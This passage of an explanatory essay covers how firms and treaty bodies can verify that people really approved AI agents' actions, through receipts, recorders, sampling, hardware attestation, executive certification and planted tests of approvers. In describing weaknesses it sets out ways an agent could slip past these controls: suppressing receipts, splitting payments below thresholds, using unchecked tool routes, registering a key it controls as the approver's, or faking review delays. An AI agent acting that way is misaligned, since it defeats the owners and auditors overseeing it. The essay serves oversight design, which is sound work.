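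The standard fields contain no approval, so Lena would still have to match each receipt with a grant. She would also need her own copy of the request, since the receipt contains only a hash of it.

Figuera acknowledges that problems remain. The worst is suppression. If the agent acts through a service that issues no receipts, the owner finds an empty log, just as if the agent had done nothing. He sketches a partial remedy in which certain services would issue a receipt every set number of seconds, whether or not the agent called them, so that a missing receipt would be suspicious. But whoever runs the agent might be able to block those receipts too.

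The public log can also return only some of an owner's receipts. If it holds twenty and returns ten, each of the ten passes every check. An owner who worries about this can download the whole log and search it herself, or insist that services publish to several logs.

A dishonest service can collude with the agent's operator and sign a receipt for an action that never happened. If the real action would have involved several services, an auditor may detect the false receipt because the others are missing. This protection is weak for bank transfers, which usually involve only one service that the agent calls.

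Figuera puts adoption of receipts at zero. Services have no reason to issue them, even though a receipt takes only about half a millisecond to create and fills less than half a kilobyte. He hopes for a legal requirement, for payment systems that settle only when there is a receipt, or for customers who would pay more for services that issue them. Lena doesn't need receipts for her payments, because her bank already produces statements. But when her agent sends a message through a supplier's web form, the supplier decides what records to keep.

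### Recorders in drones and in cars

Unlike a bank payment, a missile strike has no receiving institution that keeps its own record of the event. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed putting a "glass box" recorder on the drone to detect the launch and record the time. The most similar civilian device is the event data recorder in cars.

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that can keep to their lane at up to 130 kilometers per hour for long periods without the driver doing anything. Each must have a recorder that makes it possible to determine how the system and the driver interacted. Among other things, the recorder stores:

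- each time the driver switches the system on;
- each time the system goes off, and whether the driver used the switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake;
- each time the system asks the driver to take over, and why, for instance because of a failure or because the driver has unbuckled;
- emergency maneuvers, detected collisions, and the maneuver with which the car reduces the danger when the driver doesn't respond.

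Every entry has a date and time accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was present. The data must survive a crash and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. When the memory is full, the newest entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the regulation, the responsible working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 time stamps, or about six months of use.

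Events are easier to put in order in the car than in the drone, because a single recorder receives both the driver's input and the state of the system. The regulation requires it to record the correct order even when both fall within the same second. Sergeant Ruiz's console and his drone have separate clocks. If each were accurate only to within a second, the two seconds recorded between his order and the launch could have been anything from zero to four seconds.

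The car's recorder stores changes of control, and an investigator uses them to work out who was driving in between. This provides a small check on completeness, because two "on" entries in a row, say at 9:14 and 9:40, show that an entry is missing. But if somebody removes an "on" entry and the "off" that follows it, the remaining record looks as if the driver drove the whole stretch by hand.

The weapons scheme protects a record better once it has been made. Inspectors would collect the drone's hashes every few months, after which nobody could replace a recording unnoticed. The car regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but not that anyone deposit a hash outside the vehicle, so the protection depends on the device for as long as the data stay on it. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted hardware and software that anybody could study, whereas a car manufacturer has to convince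 a testing organization that the recorder complies before the authorities approve the model.

This lighter protection partly reflects a different purpose. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that these recorders are mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control. Courts may also use the data to decide who is liable. An adversary falsifying the record is a smaller worry there than in a war.

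The approach is spreading to driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and that these also require a recorder. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, cars that a person can also drive must make the times when the automated driving system went on and off available on a display in the vehicle.

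An office could copy this almost directly. The payment system would record every time somebody switched the approval step off or on, who did it, why, and which versions of the software and policy were running. Marek could read the list on an ordinary screen. It would be much shorter than a log of every action, and it would show whether there was an hour in March when the agent didn't need approval, which a log of individual payments might not.

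### How many actions to check

A computer should match every payment with a grant when it can. Some checks need a person, such as calling a supplier or watching a recording of an attack, and for those the auditor can examine only a sample.

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions lack approval. The chance that one randomly chosen action is fine is 0.999. The chance that 3,000 of them are all fine is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times:

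0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 0.1% of actions are unapproved, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks an auditor needs is 3 divided by the share of unapproved actions she wants to be able to detect. Detecting 1% takes about 300 checks, and detecting 0.01% takes about 30,000.

If the auditor checks 3,000 actions and finds none that lacked approval, she can say that the unapproved share is probably below 0.1%. If the share were larger, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. An agent that takes a million actions a year could still have taken hundreds without approval. The firm should therefore claim only that "fewer than one action in a thousand lacked approval", and should say how it knows.

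All of this holds only if she draws the sample from an independent record. If the agent's software leaves every unapproved payment out of its log, she will find none of them there, whether she checks 3,000 entries or all of them. If the software leaves out half, her chance of finding at least one in 3,000 entries falls from 95% to about 78%. She should pick lines from the bank statement and look for the matching grants, since starting with the grants leads only to payments that somebody approved.

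When there are few records, inspectors have to check a larger share of them, which matters for weapons. Suppose a state's registered drones carried out 200 attacks in a year and the machine made the decision in 10 of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10, a treaty body would have to open 51 recordings, about a quarter of the total. If there was only one such attack, it would have to open 190. Every recording reveals something about the state's cameras and crews, so a government would resist opening this many even if it had nothing to hide. The treaty body should also choose from the launches that the drones' own boxes recorded, because the state could leave the 10 attacks off its own list of recordings.

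## Attestation of the software that enforces approval

Sampling can show that few payments lacked approval. A firm might prefer to prove that its payment gateway can't send a large transfer without approval, which would cover every payment that passes through it. Even if the gateway's code contains this rule, a customer needs evidence that this code was running when the payments were made, not a copy with the approval step removed. Hardware attestation can provide that evidence, because a chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded.

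### How attestation works

The method needs a processor with a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the memory in this area so that the machine's administrator can't simply read it. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes the general procedure. Suppose Marek's gateway used it to satisfy the bank:

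1. The firm publishes the gateway's code and the hash of the finished program. Anyone can build the program from the code and check that the hash is the same.
2. When the server starts the gateway, the chip computes the hash of the program it is loading. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The gateway, now running in the protected area, generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one there.
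4. The bank sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip produces a report with the measurement, its own model and firmware version, the bank's number and the gateway's public key. It signs the report with a key held in the hardware.
6. The bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the measurement with the published hash.
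7. If everything matches, the bank registers the gateway's public key and from then on accepts only transfers signed with the matching secret key.

If the published code holds every transfer above 1,000 euros until a valid approval arrives, the bank now knows the approval step was present. If the payment policy is part of the measured program, the bank also knows version 3 was in force. If the code has no command for exporting the secret key, neither the agent nor the firm's administrator can copy the key and sign transfers elsewhere.

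The measured program should also contain the list of approvers and their public keys. Otherwise the firm could register under Marek's name a key that the agent controls, and the gateway would accept the agent's signatures as Marek's approval.

| What the firm does | What the bank notices |
|---|---|
| Removes the approval step | The measurement doesn't match |
| Raises the threshold in the measured policy | The measurement doesn't match |
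| Raises the threshold in a settings file that the gateway reads after starting | Nothing |
| Sends last month's report again | The random number is wrong |
| Runs the published program on an ordinary computer | The report has no valid chip signature |
| Gives the agent an account at another bank | Nothing |

The settings file is easy to deal with, because the gateway can hash it and include the hash in the report. But ANSSI warns that the same problem arises when a program loads more code after the chip has taken its measurement. The usual remedy is for each piece of software to check the next one before starting it.

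### Secrecy and reloading

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on inspecting drone software because armed forces wouldn't show their code and could replace it after the inspectors left. Both objections are weaker in a data centre.

A firm can hand over a hash without revealing its code, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a hash of secret code convinces nobody by itself. A customer would learn that some program was running unaltered, but not that it asked for approval. The simplest solution is to publish only the part that enforces the rule. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs. The chip measures the open-source guardrail, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. In principle, a state could publish the few lines of code that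 prevent a missile launch until an order arrives, and keep its target recognition secret.

If the enforcing code must also stay secret, a language model could inspect it inside the protected area and release only a score tied to the code's hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes such a scheme, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that runs safety tests on AI models in a similar way. But a developer who has access to the same auditing model can rewrite a backdoor until the model no longer detects it.

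It is harder to practice getting code past human reviewers, but they are expensive. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days reviewing the attested service that Meta built to summarize WhatsApp messages with AI. A payment gateway is much smaller, but every update changes its measurement, and somebody has to review the update.

Reloading is harder to hide from a bank than from inspectors who visit a drone base every few months, because the bank can demand a new report at any time, even before every payment. If the firm replaces the gateway overnight, the replacement has a different measurement and lacks the old gateway's key, so the bank refuses its transfers.

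Frequent checks can also cover behavior. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for catching hijacked agents on shared research computers. Every second, AEGIS collects signed evidence of what an agent is doing, such as the files it opens and the addresses it contacts, and compares this with the limits declared for the task. It detected all four kinds of attack the researchers built, with a median delay of under a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless jobs they tried. In one experiment, the declared limits alone caught 75% of the attacks, and AEGIS needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the rest.

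Both objections still apply in part. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud provider let customers check the full chain of software in a protected virtual machine, from startup to the application. A rogue administrator could use the gaps to insert code.

Two further difficulties remain for weapons. The first is that nobody can act on a missing report. The bank stops paying if the gateway stops sending reports, but a treaty body can't hold back a drone's missile when the drone stops sending them. The treaty body also may not know whether the state is cheating or the enemy has jammed the radio.

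The other difficulty is that the state has the drone and can take it apart in its own laboratories. Chip manufacturers don't promise protection against people with physical access to the machine. If Marek's firm rents a server, however, it never touches the chip and would need the cloud company's help to attack it.

### Guarantees built into AI chips and drones

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose to address the problem of physical access for AI chips by adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI device and sealing it in an enclosure. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it disables the device. The processor could prove how a government or company had used the chip, for instance that it had followed agreed safety rules when training a model. It could also block forbidden uses.

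Rival powers would have to trust this processor. They could design it together, or each could build its own version and have the device lock whenever the two versions gave different outputs. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the same technology might let states prove that their drones require a human in the loop, but they call the idea "still quite speculative". If the processor could only report, a state could stop the reports and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it to and could respond in kind. A processor that could block an attack would offer a stronger guarantee, but nobody has worked out how to turn arms control commitments into rules that a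 chip can check, or how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out.

The first of these looks partly solvable. A chip can check a rule like "Don't fire without an order signed with a registered officer's key", much as the gateway checks its rule about large transfers. The familiar gap would remain, since somebody else may be using the officer's key. Swapping the chip looks much harder to prevent.

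In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that even data-centre chips are ready for use between rival states. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also propose separate monitoring devices that could be attached to existing chips and examined by both sides.

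American lawmakers are considering a much more modest guarantee in the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips abroad, to prevent smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 sets a deadline of one year after enactment. An industry association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could implement them. In mid-November the bill was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Location checks would help a government count the machines in a country, but not find out what software they run.

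### Working systems and their costs

Attested AI services, such as Meta's, already exist outside the laboratory. Baker and colleagues also mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the research system that comes closest to attesting an approval step. Omega runs agents in a protected virtual machine and checks each tool request against a written policy, using a program that the agent can't modify. A policy can include the rule "userAllows", which makes Omega ask the user for permission before a particular tool runs. The user gets the result, the relevant part of the log, and a signed report that covers the model, the agent, the policy, the input and the output. A customer could therefore check that an "ask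 first" rule applied to a particular request. However, the prototype lacked the hardware feature that is supposed to isolate the agents from the program supervising them.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a similar check, which blocks a request if the agent's model, tools or standing instructions differ from the approved versions. The check has run only in a simulation without attestation hardware.

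Attestation delays are tolerable for an action such as a payment. Omega needed 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but it can reuse most of these results. Attesting the input and output of each request added about 0.2 seconds. Each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a complete attestation in about 1.2 seconds.

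Jin and colleagues tested their guardrail with OpenClaw, a popular agent program. Running it in the protected area made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.005 seconds to verify. The server cost about $140 a month instead of $8, mainly because the protected area needs more memory. To test whether cheating would be detected, the researchers altered the guardrail 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and verification detected every alteration.

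Attesting the language model itself usually requires protected graphics chips (GPUs). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a slowdown of 4% to 8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% without the right configuration. They work for Confidential.ai and didn't measure how long attestation takes. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a mathematical proof of which model produced an output would slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

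A firm that only wants to prove human approval can avoid most of these drawbacks. The bank doesn't need to know which model proposed a payment if the gateway holds every large transfer for Marek's approval. The gateway is a small program that doesn't need a GPU, and an extra second per payment hardly matters.

### Correct attestation of the wrong thing

A valid report identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. If a bug makes the gateway read 4,800 Swiss francs as 48, the payment will go out without approval and the attestation will still be valid. Jin and colleagues could prove that their content filter had run, but the filter recognized only 54% of unsafe messages. They warn against advertising such a proof as "proof of safety", partly because a dishonest developer can study the open-source filter and find ways around it. Forough and colleagues note that a model sabotaged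 during training will still pass attestation.

The policy may also be too lax. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that addresses the mismatch between what an approver sees and what the agent does. It turns each request into a fixed description, creates the approval screen from that description, has the user's phone sign the description's hash, and executes only the stored version. But they report that approval can't stop effects the policy already allows. An agent that splits Lena's invoice into five transfers of 960 euros would get past an attested gateway too.

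Forough and colleagues also warn that an operator may be able to return a protected machine to an earlier state. Suppose the gateway has just used Marek's approval to pay Brandt Saws 240,000 euros, and somebody restores the gateway to its state a minute earlier. Its list of used one-time numbers no longer includes the one from that approval, so it could make the payment again. The measurement would be unchanged. The bank can prevent the second payment by keeping its own list of used numbers.

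The hardware also has weaknesses. ANSSI says that attackers and researchers have regularly circumvented these protections since they appeared about ten years ago, and doesn't consider them secure against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Firmware updates can fix some of them, so the bank should reject reports from chips with outdated firmware. ANSSI still recommends the technology as an extra layer of defense. That seems right for a furniture maker, which is unlikely to attack a rented chip to hide an unapproved payment, but a military with its own laboratories might well attack a chip to hide an autonomous weapon.

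### Other routes and private machines

An agent can still bypass an attested gateway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a second agent calls an email tool by an unchecked route. Similarly, a bank's rule that transfers must be signed protects a company's account at that bank, but not its credit card with another bank.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run an agent on a home computer that nobody checks. According to ANSSI, manufacturers now offer these protections only on server chips, so a home computer probably can't produce a suitable report. Even if it could, the owner would have no reason to send the report to anyone. Attestation therefore works only where somebody can demand it. For example, a bank can refuse transfers from unattested software, but a supplier's mailbox accepts email from any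 program.

### Executives who sign for their controls

A chip's attestation can't show that the firm has no second gateway or forgotten credit card. Marek can sign a personal attestation that it has neither, but a customer needs some reason to believe him. American financial reporting law is meant to provide such a reason by penalizing false statements.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to sign a certification with each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statements. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

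An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum for willful false certification is twenty years and $5 million. Executives may also have to repay bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls over financial reporting.

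An executive who signs a false statement also risks being reported by employees who know the truth and could receive large rewards for disclosing it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a US program that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people's reports about Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards.

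The main weakness of the certification rules is that prosecutors must prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under them, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. This requirement may make a chief executive who never asks how the AI agents work harder to convict than one who investigates.

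The American law wouldn't cover Marek's firm, which isn't a public company, and it deals with financial reporting, not agents that send emails. But a customer could write a similar duty into a contract. Marek would list every account, key and tool the agent could use in March, state that the approval step was on throughout the month, describe how he had checked, and agree to pay a fixed sum if any of this proved false.

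A general can also sign a statement, but the state that could punish him for lying may benefit from the lie. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their methods for verifying AI agreements because both are relatively simple and have precedents. They caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An accountant who reports Marek's unapproved payments may lose a job, but a drone operator who reports an autonomous strike to a foreign inspector during a war may be charged with treason.

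## Evidence that the approver made a real decision

Suppose everything in Marek's statement is true. The approval step was on throughout March, the gateway ran the published code, and every large payment on the bank statement has a grant from Lena. She may still have clicked "approve" all 26 times while talking on the phone, in which case her approvals would be just as valid and the auditor's file would look the same. To find out whether Lena decided anything, an auditor has to look at how she approves, and may have to test her.

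### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a bad request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need users' approval by default before it ran commands or changed files.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

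The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a language model that reviews each action and allows or blocks it. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
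| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but regular breaks would not have made the testers reliable, because even early on they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

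Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells Claude Code, published the study to explain why it was switching users to the automated check, and says that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing if a practice database disappeared. Lena could lose her job over a bad payment, so she may well look harder. People who know they are being evaluated usually try to do well, though, and these testers still missed most of the dangerous commands.

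Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could hide large differences between people. Every tester may have been alert about one time in seven, or one tester in seven may have always been careful while the rest never looked. A firm would need to test an approver more than once to know which kind it has.

Anthropic found a similar but weaker pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

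### What people approve when they can read the request

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got much better results from people with no software background. Yan preregistered the experiment's measurements and main analyses. In August 2026, 113 participants each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The screen described every action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

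One group reviewed each action separately and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions without asking and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. It blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%.

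The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still did reliably worse than the group that approved each action, but not reliably worse than the group with the model. Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

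A company could make this look like excellent control by showing an auditor a policy the user wrote herself and her approval of nine out of ten of the unrequested actions that ran. It could also add her sincere statement that she felt in control, since participants in all three groups said they did.

Still, someone who approves an unrequested action may have read it first. In the group asked to approve each action separately, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. People who weren't reading would have approved both about equally often. Some of those who approved the call probably thought it was a good idea.

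Yan's 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the bad requests were so different. But Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in words they understood, which probably helped.

Clear wording matters because many approval screens leave out what an approver needs to know. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. User review had contributed to the problem in 105 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a request that didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, so even a careful approver who sees only those words can't tell what it will do.

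These reports show that a firm can record a genuine approval from an attentive person who had no way to make an informed choice. They can't measure how often human review fails, because nobody files a complaint when a careful user refuses a bad command.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported a similar problem in war, involving Lavender, an AI system that they said the Israeli military had used to choose targets in Gaza. The publications' sources in Israeli intelligence said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how closely they resembled known militants, according to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths* (Meyer, 2024). At one point its list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names.

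The best-known detail comes from a single source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". They would normally spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* says the report relied on six unnamed sources, and Meyer notes that his own magazine, Fortune, could not verify their accounts.

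The military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The Conversation also reports that the military said analysts must examine targets independently.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) compares the press and military accounts and finds them partly consistent. An army can require an independent examination while an officer with hundreds of names to review spends 20 seconds on each. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems.

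If the sources were right, the check was far too weak for its purpose. They said Lavender identified militants with about 90% accuracy. If that applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would have removed only the women among them.

Twenty seconds can be enough time for a real decision. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request (142 seconds for 18 requests), and they could tell a phone call to the airport from a public post. An officer who had followed the same man for a month might also need only 20 seconds to confirm a decision. But an officer who has never seen a man's name before can't establish in that time whether he is a combatant and who else is in his house.

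Sealed records could help settle such a dispute, but the version that Gubrud and Altmann proposed covers only the weapon's console, starting just before the operator selects the target. In the reported use of Lavender, the intelligence officer checked the name earlier, at a desk, so these records would have missed the check. To disprove the 20-second claim, a state would also have to seal records of when analysts opened and approved each file and what they looked at in between.

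### Time and workload

Timing can reveal an empty approval even when nobody knows what the approver was thinking. Kallenborn suggests using sensors to look for drones that react far faster than a person could. He also doubts that individual operators could control every drone in a swarm of hundreds. Altmann would demand a state's records on the same two grounds.

Kallenborn notes, however, that hundreds of drones can fly at once along preprogrammed routes without making any decisions about targets on the way. A better sign of autonomy than the number of drones is that many of them change their behavior together when something unexpected happens.

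In an office, the calculation can be very simple. Suppose a firm says that one person carefully reviews 500 requests a day, and that a careful review takes two minutes:

500 × 2 minutes = 1,000 minutes ≈ 16 hours and 40 minutes

The claim can't be true of somebody who works eight hours. Even with no breaks or other work, she would have at most 58 seconds per request. For this check, an auditor needs each person's number of approvals and working hours, and a minimum review time. The auditor should set the minimum before seeing the records, for instance by timing a few people as they compare an invoice with the order and the supplier's account number.

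The authorization server's timestamps also show the longest time an approver could have spent reading each request. If the server sends Lena a request at 11:14:06 and receives her approval at 11:14:10, she had at most four seconds to read it. She might have studied the invoice earlier, so the auditor should ask her before drawing a conclusion. But if she approves 26 unfamiliar payments in four seconds each, that is strong evidence that she wasn't making real decisions.

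A long interval between request and approval doesn't prove that Lena considered the request, because it may have sat on her phone while she ate lunch. An agent that can approve requests as its owner could also fake the timing by waiting 90 seconds before clicking. A delay would slow a weapon whose autonomy was attractive for its speed, but an invoice due on Friday can easily wait.

Changes over time are often more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes watching for three signs: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when requests are more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. If Marek spends nine seconds each on a 1,200-euro repair and on 240,000 euros for a new supplier, he probably isn't reviewing either properly. Falling review times alone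 are ambiguous, since people also get faster as they learn.

The approval rate alone says very little about whether the approver made a real decision. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, which would be the right rate if 97% of the requests were sensible. An auditor has to know which requests are bad to find out whether users would refuse them.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, someone puts a fake dangerous request among the real ones and records whether the approver catches it. Airport security does the same with software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

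Suppose Marek wants to claim that Lena catches at least 90% of fraudulent payments. If her true rate were exactly 90%, her chance of catching 29 fakes in a row would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

With a lower rate, the chance would be smaller still. So if she catches 29 out of 29, Marek can make the claim with 95% confidence. Catching 28 out of 28 isn't enough, because an approver with a 90% rate would do that 5.2% of the time. If she misses one, she needs to catch 45 out of 46.

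Exposing a bad approver is much quicker. An approver who caught 13.6% of fakes, as Anthropic's testers did, would have only a 0.25% chance of catching all of the first three.

With one fake request a month, Lena's test would take almost two and a half years. With one a week it would take about seven months, but she approves about 26 large payments a month, so roughly one in seven requests on her screen would be fake. Frequent tests may also make her more careful than usual. This helps while the tests continue, but her score wouldn't apply after they stopped. Marek approves only a few very large payments a year, so planted tests can't certify him.

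A useful test also has to meet several conditions:

- The gateway must discard a fake payment even if Lena approves it.
- Somebody outside the firm should write the fakes. The firm could otherwise make them absurdly easy or warn Lena that one was coming.
- The fakes should resemble real fraud, such as the usual supplier and amount with a new account number.
- Lena must be able to detect the problem with the information and time she normally has.
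- The auditor must also count the legitimate payments she refuses, since an approver who refuses everything will catch every fake.

The fakes should also break a written rule, because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. So Lena hasn't necessarily failed if she approves something that only a cautious person would refuse.

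Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate them. If Lena's bonus depends on her score, she has a reason to learn what the fakes look like, and the score will then be a worse measure of how she treats real fraud.

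Planted tests work badly in combat. A crew that expects fake targets on its screens might carelessly approve a real one, thinking it is a test, or hesitate when an actual missile is approaching. Armed forces can use simulators instead, but a crew in a simulator knows that nobody will die. A treaty body also could not put a fake target on another country's console, whereas a bank could send Lena a fake request with Marek's agreement.

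### Adding a second reviewer

If one person misses too much, a firm can ask two. Suppose both are as unreliable as Anthropic's testers and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one of them catches a dangerous request is:

1 − 0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.25

Two reviewers catch about 25%, which is still poor. It would take 16 of them to do better than the automated check's 89%.

Even 25% is probably optimistic, because the reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both see the same confusing screen, and each may assume that the other has looked properly. If they missed exactly the same requests, the second reviewer would catch none of the first one's mistakes.

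In Anthropic's data, the human testers' mistakes overlapped strongly with those of the automated check. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6, apparently because some commands were hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, both people must know the task well enough to notice an error. A firm can get closer to that standard by giving its reviewers different checks. Lena could call the supplier to confirm the account number while Marek checks that the firm ordered the saw, so a forged email that fools one doesn't automatically fool the other. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the approval and that they record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Lena and Marek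 should likewise decide before seeing each other's answers.

An auditor can plant fakes for the pair and measure their joint catch rate directly, which avoids having to assume anything about independence.

### Should an audit insist on a person?

If a machine catches more than six times as many dangerous commands as a person, an auditor who requires Lena to click to approve commands could make the firm less safe.

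Acting on its study, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A firm that has never looked at this setting may therefore have no person approving most of its agent's actions, and it shouldn't tell customers that a person approves them.

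#### The case for automated review

An automated check doesn't get tired, and it is far easier to test than Lena. Testing her with 29 fake requests would take at least seven months, while an auditor could give the check 10,000 overnight and repeat the test after every update. The auditor could then use attestation to show that the version that passed was the one running in March.

Anthropic's check also has some protection against manipulation. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so a manipulated agent's explanations can't influence its decision. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

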